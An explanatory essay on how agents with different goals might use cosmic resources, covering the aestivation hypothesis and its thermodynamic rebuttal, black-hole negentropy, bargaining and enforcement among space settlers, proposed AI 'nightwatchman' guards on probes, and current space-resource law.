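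They suggest that an agent that wants to compute should therefore gather its resources quickly and then sleep. They call this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals. It might explain why we see no aliens, if most of them are waiting for the universe to get colder.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a working computer heats itself. The table shows how many bits an agent could erase by turning all the ordinary matter in a supercluster (a group of galaxy clusters) into energy.

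| How the agent uses the energy | Working temperature (degrees above absolute zero) | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| At today's background temperature | 2.7 | 10⁸⁵ |
| Spread over 10³³ years, in case atoms decay | 0.000008 | 10⁹⁰ |
| Slowly enough that heat causes almost no errors | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁹³ |
| As slowly as physics allows | 10⁻³⁰ | 10¹¹⁵ |

(The paper prints 10⁸⁰ in the second case, but its inputs give 10⁹⁰.) In the last case, the computer has to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider a temperature of 10⁻⁸ degrees more realistic, which reduces the gain from 10³⁰ to a few hundred million. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years.

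Waiting would still multiply a settler's computing by a few hundred million. Expanding with probes at 99 percent of light speed would give it about 69,000 times the mass that lies within 100 million parsecs of home, so the gain from waiting would be thousands of times larger. An agent with linear value should do both, since the two gains multiply. An agent with bounded value might get all the computing it could want by waiting at home. Sandberg and colleagues think such stay-at-home civilizations could be common, but point out that staying home is risky if others are expanding.

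### The reply from thermodynamics

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the agent doesn't need to wait, because erasing bits uses up negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy (roughly, disorder) and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any temperature.

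A computer can erase its memory today without sending waste heat into the sky, contrary to what the case for waiting assumes. The universe is full of things at different temperatures, such as hot stars and cold dust. An engine that runs on such a difference can move disorder from the computer's memory into the colder body, until the two bodies reach the same temperature. None of the heat goes into the sky, so the agent can still gain as much by using the colder sky later. Sandberg and colleagues had allowed that another kind of ordered store could be used to erase memory, but they assumed that making one would usually take work. Bennett and colleagues answer that plenty of these stores already exist in nature.

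Waiting helps only after an agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. The sky is then the only colder thing left. If the matter has heat capacity *C* and temperature *T*ᴿ, and the sky has temperature *T*, the agent can erase

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*ᴿ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᴿ/*T*))

bits. Suppose the sky starts at the same temperature as the matter and then halves in temperature ten times. An agent that waits until the end gets about 1,016 units of erasure, where one unit is *C*/(*k* ln 2). An agent that runs its engine after each halving gets about 0.31 units each time, or 3.1 in all. So patience does pay, but not until everything else has run out.

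Even then, the agent could build a large box, trap some of the background radiation in it, and use that as another store for entropy. The walls take matter, so a settler has a reason to claim even matter that is otherwise useless. Bennett and colleagues also say the case for or against waiting is the same for any project that uses up negentropy, whether that is computing or making galaxy-sized works of art.

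Bennett and colleagues' main point seems right, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly. He and Hanson had disagreed for years about what is scarce. In the mailing list thread *for the fermi paradox fans* (Sandberg, 2014), they discussed whether an agent should count its energy or its negentropy. But the reply by Bennett and colleagues uses a simple model that leaves out the falling density of the background radiation. They warn that this omission could undermine both arguments, and say it's unclear whether there would be any reason to wait in a more realistic model.

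### Goals that would wait

The dispute matters most to impatient agents. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the value of a stored joule grows only as fast as the universe stretches, by about one part in 15 billion a year. An agent that discounts the future faster than that should compute now and give up the huge gain from waiting. If Bennett and colleagues are right, that agent can compute now and lose almost nothing, provided it computes in the right way.

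The risk of losing the stored resources has the same effect as impatience. If the store has a one in a billion chance of being destroyed each year, it will almost certainly not last 270 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to be much safer than that. They add that an agent that discounts only the time it experiences could switch itself off, so the wait would seem instant.

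A paperclip maker has little to gain by waiting, because it will run out of matter before it runs out of energy. If it wants each paperclip to exist for as long as possible, it should start making them in every galaxy that can no longer help extend the frontier.

For an agent that wants happy lives, the best time to use resources depends on how people live. Minds that run on computers could benefit from waiting for a colder universe, as any other computation could. People with warm bodies who want to live under real stars should live while the stars shine. Someone who values wild nature can't postpone it, because they value events such as star formation and galaxy collisions, some of which an agent saving matter for later would want to prevent.

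### When two galaxies together are worth more than two apart

All these agents get at most twice the value from twice the matter, but black holes might make the value of matter grow faster than the amount. Wei Dai has cited them as a reason why the contest for the universe isn't constant-sum, an idea that goes back to a mailing list exchange with Hanson. In *the ultimate refrigerator*, Wei Dai (1997) suggested that advanced civilizations would live near black holes to keep their computers cool. A black hole with the mass of the Sun is less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, so erasing a bit next to it would take tens of millions of times less energy than in open space.

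Hanson replied that negentropy, not energy, is the real resource, and that black holes are by far its largest source. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and its radius is proportional to its mass, so its entropy grows with the square of its mass. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ bits, while the Sun itself has only about 10⁵⁸. The difference is the number of unwanted bits that an owner of that mass could dispose of by turning it into a black hole.

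If two black holes of equal mass merge without losing mass, the new hole has twice the mass and four times the entropy of either original, so merging doubles the total entropy. Ten equal holes have a tenth of the entropy they would have if they merged into one in the same way.

For an agent that wants to erase as many bits as possible, the value of matter therefore depends on how much of it is in one place. This changes the payoffs in Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy, in which each player ends with 0.75 of a galaxy after a race and 1 after an agreement. If value is the square of mass, the race leaves each player with a value of about 0.56. If they agree to combine both galaxies into one black hole and share its use, the hole is worth 4, or 2 to each.

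Wei Dai concluded that cooperation should do better than burning the cosmic commons. But this requires both players to want computation. A paperclip maker has no reason to put its share of resources into a black hole, though it might sell that share. Sharing a black hole also requires trust, since whoever controls it controls everyone's investment.

Physics also limits how quickly an agent can use its resources. In the same 1997 exchange, Wei Dai calculated that a shell at 1 degree above absolute zero around a black hole of the Sun's mass could get rid of 6.5 × 10²³ bits a second, or about 2 × 10⁴³ bits in a trillion years, a tiny part of what the hole could hold. Hanson wrote in *for the fermi paradox fans* that the time it takes to build and use huge black holes is probably the main factor in when negentropy gets used. So an agent that wants computation may have to use its resources late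 even if a colder sky doesn't help.

The square rule also applies only to matter that the agent can bring together. Matter that remains scattered among distant clusters has linear value.

### Bringing galaxies home

Whether an agent wants its resources in one place affects which galaxies it should aim for. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much mass a settler could send back to its home supercluster. At each distant place, the settler turns part of the local matter into light and uses it as exhaust to push the rest home. The best possible rocket can bring back 58 percent of the mass from a place receding at half the speed of light, and 23 percent from one receding at 90 percent of light speed. The places also recede faster by the time the first probes arrive, which lowers the share further. Even with probes at light speed, the settler can collect only 7.7 percent of the mass it can reach,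 but this is still about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster.

By those figures, the mass in reach amounts to about 35,000 superclusters, of which only 2,700 superclusters' worth could be brought home. An agent with linear value should therefore leave the mass where it is. An agent whose value grows with the square of the mass in each place gets a value of 35,000 by leaving the superclusters separate and about 7 million by bringing home what it can. It should bring the mass home, even though transport uses up over nine tenths of it.

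That conclusion assumes the settler can turn any kind of matter into thrust. Sandberg and colleagues say the yield falls by two orders of magnitude if gas and dark matter can't power the trip. The settler would then bring home about 27 superclusters, worth 730 separate ones. If it could still drop gas and dark matter into nearby black holes without bringing them home, it should stay scattered.

General relativity also limits how much mass an agent can gather in a small centre. A mass *M* becomes a black hole if it fits within a radius proportional to *M*. For 2,700 superclusters, this radius is about 300 million light years, several times the radius of the Milky Way's neighbourhood of clusters. An agent that wants one enormous black hole might welcome this, but one that wants a single great city would have to keep most of its resources far outside the city.

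The home supercluster in this calculation has a radius of only about 160 million light years, a little over half of that, so it couldn't hold everything sent to it.

Sandberg and colleagues also consider sending energy instead of matter. The settler turns a distant galaxy's mass into radiation and beams half of it to a receiver at home, with the other half going the opposite way to balance the push. The beam loses energy as space stretches on the way. If the expansion is already close to exponential, a probe travels at nearly light speed, and the beam leaves as soon as it arrives, then the share of the beam's energy that reaches home from a galaxy now *d* billion light years away is about

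1 − *d*/(16.5 − *d*).

| Distance today (billion light years) | Share of the beam's energy that arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 7 | 26% |
| 8 | 6% |

Nothing sent home from beyond Ord's limit of 8.2 billion light years arrives, so this agent has no use for most of the galaxies in range, except perhaps to keep others out of them. Even if it converted everything within the limit to energy perfectly and aimed all of it at home, it would receive less than 5 percent of the reachable energy.

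Speed also matters less to it. Going from half the speed of light to nearly the full speed gives it just under three times as much energy, while a settler that is happy with scattered colonies gets eight times as many galaxies.

This settler can't put off using its distant galaxies either. If it takes 2 billion years to convert a galaxy 7 billion light years away, the share of the energy that arrives falls from 26 percent to about 16. Stars release energy much too slowly, so the settler would probably feed the galaxy's matter to spinning black holes, which can release up to 42 percent of its mass as energy. It also has to tell its probes in advance where to aim, because the receiver will have moved by the time the beam arrives and no correction can reach them in time. It can't expand first and decide later, because most of its galaxies would be out of range by the time it decided.

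### One conversation or many homes

An agent may want a centre for reasons unrelated to energy. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish goals that require contact, such as knowledge shared by a whole civilization, from goals that don't, such as the happiness or beauty of each place. Cosmic expansion will eventually cut every cluster off from the others, so an agent that wants contact gains little from settling beyond its own supercluster. Even there, a message takes 326 million years to cross. An agent that values happy lives wherever they occur loses nothing when its colonies can no longer communicate.

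These differences should be visible. Moving galaxies' worth of matter would turn much of it into radiation that could be detected from far away. Astronomers have found nothing like it, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that no civilization in the surveyed parts of the sky is trying to gather as much connected matter as it can. Any sleeping civilizations nearby must want little beyond their own region or not mind being cut off. *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, a post on Sandberg's blog, argues more generally that we can work out what various goals entail without knowing which are right, and can then learn something about a distant civilization's goals from what it does.

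### Goals that leave space empty

Some agents might not want distant galaxies. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that advanced AIs may gain so little from extra resources that they have no reason to colonise. It also predicts that they will be cooperative, citing evidence that people have become less violent over time and share more as they get richer. In *On the Trajectories of Planetary Civilizations* (2022), Wong and Bartlett start from research showing that a city's energy use and output grow faster than its population. They propose that a civilization growing like this either burns out or learns to put stability first and gives up expansion as a goal.

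Such civilizations could exist, but space would stay empty only if every other civilization left it empty too. Sandberg and colleagues raise this objection to all explanations that rely on advanced civilizations agreeing, because a single unusual civilization, or one group within it, is enough to break the pattern. A civilization that wants to be sure space stays empty has to stop others from settling it.

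Keeping resources unused requires nearly the same expansion as using them. Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilization to leave machines behind that keep latecomers from taking its resources, for instance by stopping anyone from launching self-replicating probes. The machines could be few and hard to see. If they slowly add backup copies, they have some chance of lasting indefinitely. An agent that wants to preserve wilderness could use the same machines, and would have to hurry, as would an agent guarding a living planet.

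After it arrives, a guard that is saving matter for later might stop large stars from forming, while one that is protecting nature would let them form and explode. Bennett and colleagues hope that a civilization that uses nearly everything would at least keep a few stars and supernovae as a public art project.

The guard that protects nature is also weaker, because it can't turn the galaxy into weapons. Sandberg and colleagues sketch a model of war in which an attacker calls in forces from an ever larger region around the target. In that model, the resources an attacker has to use grow with the defender's firepower to the power of 1.5. If the guard had a hundredth of the firepower that the galaxy could support, an attacker could take the galaxy with a thousandth of the resources needed against a fully armed defender. The guard can leave nearly all of the galaxy wild if holding a place is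 easy enough. Otherwise it has to use up part of what it came to protect, and how much depends on how strong its rivals are.

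## Agreements made before launch

A guard that wants to keep a galaxy wild needs fewer weapons if its rivals have agreed to stay away, and two settlers who want the same galaxies could agree not to race for them. Each side's goals determine whether they can reach such an agreement. Whether it lasts depends on who can enforce it once the probes have left.

Carlsmith describes two ways competition can go wrong. It can leave every side worse off than an available alternative would, as in a wasteful race for the universe or an arms race in which both countries would prefer smaller arsenals. He is optimistic that the sides can coordinate to avoid this, because nobody wants the waste. Competition can also favor one side because of its values. A settler that holds back may persuade a paperclip maker to do the same, since both want galaxies they can use, but Carlsmith thinks this won't work on a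 locust.

### What a rival would accept

The distinction only partly holds in Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy. Two ordinary settlers who each own half of the first galaxy end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each if they race for the second, and 1 each if they agree not to.

A rival that cares only about new territory wins 71 percent of the second galaxy in a race and leaves the settler with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. If the settler offers the rival the same 71 percent without a race, the rival loses nothing by accepting, and the settler ends with 0.79. Both do better if the rival instead trades its half of the first galaxy for all of the second. Each then has a whole galaxy, as two ordinary settlers would.

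A settler can therefore make a deal with this kind of locust, but the locust's values still give it an advantage. If the two don't swap, the locust gets at least 71 percent of the new galaxy, while an ordinary rival would get half. If the locust bargains hard, it could get almost 91 percent, the point at which the settler would do just as well by racing.

Bargaining cannot work with a rival that wants as much as possible burned, no matter who burns it. Suppose the settler's score is what it keeps, and the rival's score is everything either side burns. In a race, the rival burns its own half galaxy and the 71 percent it wins, while the settler burns 0.21 competing with it. The rival scores 1.41 and the settler 0.59. No agreement can raise the total above 2, the number of galaxies, so neither side can gain unless the other loses. A rival that values only its own burning is easier to deal with,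 because it doesn't mind if the settler saves the 0.21.

Some differences in goals make agreement easier. An impatient agent places little value on other galaxies, so it might trade its claim to all of them for a few more nearby stars.

### Who gains by refusing to sign

With more than two parties, one of them may do better by staying out of an agreement. In the ten-player version of the contest, each player ends with 0.2 of a galaxy if all ten agree not to race. If one refuses and the other nine respond as a bloc, the refuser does best to burn its whole tenth of a galaxy, and the bloc does best to burn about 0.22. The refuser then wins 0.32 of the second galaxy, more than the 0.2 it would have had by signing, and each member of the bloc ends with about 0.15.

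The nine could deter refusal by committing in advance to burn more than 0.4 against anyone who refuses, which would leave the refuser with less than 0.2. A refuser would have reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would lower each member's holdings only from 0.152 to about 0.144.

The threat doesn't work on a refuser that wants only new territory. Signing would get it a tenth of the second galaxy. To keep it from winning more than that by refusing, the bloc would have to burn the entire 0.9 of a galaxy it owns. The bloc would give up much less by offering the refuser 32 percent to sign, but that would give the other nine a reason to refuse as well.

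Assadi lists hidden information and the difficulty of making binding commitments as obstacles to agreement even among rational agents. Better technology, such as reliable lie detection, might reduce them. He also reasons that the chance that nothing stops competition from shaping the future is at least the chance that world government, strong coordination and strong defence all fail to arrive. If each has an even chance of arriving once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is one in eight.

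### Enforcing rules across light years

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) asked what would happen in deep space if police pursued criminals or a powerful group tried to restrain weaker ones. They concluded that competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand en masse to claim as much as possible.

Fleeing works well. If fugitives leave at 99 percent of light speed with a one-year lead, pursuers at 99.9 percent need 111 years to catch them, and pursuers who only match the fugitives' speed never do. Hanson adds that a distant target can evade long-range weapons by moving unpredictably.

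Punishing offenders later is no easier, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Civilizations in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, and each would prefer that another one acted. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message sent at the speed of light would take more than four years to reach the nearest star.

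A government at home can still send new orders for a while after launch, if the makers designed the probes to obey them. The table shows how long after launch an order can leave home and still reach a destination before the probes do, ignoring cosmic expansion.

| Distance of the place | Probes at 99% of light speed | Probes at 99.9% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light years | 10 years | 1 year |
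| 100,000 light years (about the width of the Milky Way) | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 billion light years | 10 million years | 1 million years |

A faster race therefore leaves less time to settle the rules after launch.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought proposes that every probe carry an AI to enforce the agreement. This "nightwatchman" would be far more capable than any human, and is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and enforces contracts. The AI would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony and monitor the colony's industry. It would stop colonists from triggering vacuum decay or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and block any probe that broke the rules against racing or left without a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise, the colonists could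 govern themselves.

The guard could also enforce trades. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in Andromeda each agree to use some resources as the other would like. Without a guard, either could cheat and keep benefiting for 2 million years before the other found out.

Forethought says the guards must be in place before the first probe that could win a race leaves, because a colony might outrun or overpower a guard that arrived later. Slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves don't need a guard. People might have to delay launch to work out the rules. A patient agent would lose very little by waiting, but everyone who could launch would have to wait.

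The guards would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, to be well below one. With 20 billion galaxies of 100 million stars each, the chance of failure per star system would have to be well below one in 2 billion billion. Forethought concedes that nobody can achieve this today, but thinks backups, error correction and mathematical proofs that software is correct might make it possible. The ban on racing needs less reliable enforcement than a ban on triggering vacuum decay, because a colony that races takes some of what others wanted, while vacuum decay destroys everything its bubble can reach.

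The danger also affects whether every guard should have the same design. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every probe carries the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all the guards fail. If each of ten designs guards a tenth of the colonies, the chance that all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent. Variety is therefore better protection against a tyrannical guard or a local race, while a single design is better against vacuum decay, where one failure may be enough for disaster.

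Agreeing to carry guards would affect some settlers much more than others. A paperclip maker would lose little if its guard took up few resources. Someone who wants to settle space to escape surveillance would lose much of the reason for going, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Forethought accepts that its proposal conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy, and suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has cut the galaxies off from each other. A disaster in one galaxy then couldn't spread, but nothing would stop its inhabitants from creating suffering there.

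### The dangers of a single authority

Carlsmith thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locusts, but the means frighten him, including bans on certain kinds of agents and limits on settlement, reproduction and technology. He compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He says people who support central control tend to picture their favourite version of it, and may get tyranny or a stagnant, uniform world instead. Control might also fail, because the authority would have to foresee conflicts within its own ranks and stop competition at every level.

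How much of this danger to accept depends on how bad the outcome of unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and that consciousness might come with intelligence. He is less hopeful that pleasure and beauty would. He still thinks the outcome could plausibly be bad enough that people shouldn't simply let competition run.

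A government could avoid the problem by founding no colonies and bringing resources home instead. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that one might prefer this because it couldn't control distant settlements for long. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could collect at most 7.7 percent of the mass within reach. A government that values resources in proportion to their quantity would therefore give up more than nine tenths of what it could have had to stay in control, and it would still have to trust the machines that collected the rest.

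### What the law says about claims

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to claim the Moon or any other celestial body by use, occupation or any other means. It also requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* explains that the treaty rules out an exclusive mining claim. But Su's *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (2022) argues that the ban is meant to prevent conflict over territory and doesn't extend to exploiting lifeless material. On that reading, it is unclear what would stop a probe from taking an entire asteroid apart.

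Governments are already trying to settle through practice whether resources extracted in space can be owned. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small samples of lunar soil from four companies, and *Space mining*, a book chapter, links the purchases to a reading of the treaty that allows such ownership. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have licensing systems for space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property, according to Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025). No global body has clear authority over space resources. The 1979 Moon Agreement proposed an international regime for mining, but it has only 17 parties, none of them a major spacefaring nation, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the space frontier*.

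Rules for the deep sea face the same problem of countries refusing to join. The philosopher Matthew Silk (2024) notes that the United States declined to ratify the treaty behind the International Seabed Authority. The Authority is supposed to share the profits of mining fairly, but it had not authorised any commercial mining when he wrote. Some Americans want fewer restrictions in space too. Arena Magazine's *An American Moon economy* argues that a Moon that belongs to everyone will attract neither investment nor pioneers.

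*Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) looks for lessons in two organisations that have done better, the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union. Everyone benefits when radio signals don't interfere and letters cross borders, so these bodies are good models for Carlsmith's first kind of problem, but they are less helpful for dealing with a country that expects to win the race.

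### Dividing the galaxies in advance

*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests two approaches to space resources. Governments could agree that the Outer Space Treaty makes it illegal to simply seize them, or they could design a replacement for the present arrangement now, since it may collapse once the resources become valuable enough. A longer essay, *How to make the future better*, adds that the rules could be temporary or conditional, for instance taking effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also favours deciding early how to allocate property and restrict weapons, because long delays to space activity may require more international agreement than is feasible.

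The most detailed plan accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. A critical post, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, describes the plan's main features. People would receive claims to space resources, which they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period. A tenth of the resources would go to people as a reward for altruistic behaviour. One option is to release resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium.

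The critic objects that the rich would buy up the claims and keep them forever, much as a few people gained control of Russian state companies after ordinary citizens sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. The critic would forbid the sale of shares, or allocate only the first 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later process. A commenter warns that people would copy themselves to collect more shares, and the critic suggests counting all copies as one person.

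How much a seller loses depends on what they want. Someone who can get nearly everything they want from one galaxy loses little by selling the rest. The critic has in mind people who want to live as long as possible, and a thousand galaxies might support a life about a thousand times as long as one would.

Both schedules also have to work at a distance. If settlers travel at 99 percent of light speed, those at home would have to assign a new shell every ten years for their decision to reach each shell before the settlers do. In the plan's own schedule, if the gaps keep growing tenfold, the tenth share is due after 10 billion years. By then, a message from home could reach only about a sixth of the galaxies now in range, so guards already in the other galaxies would have to award the rest.
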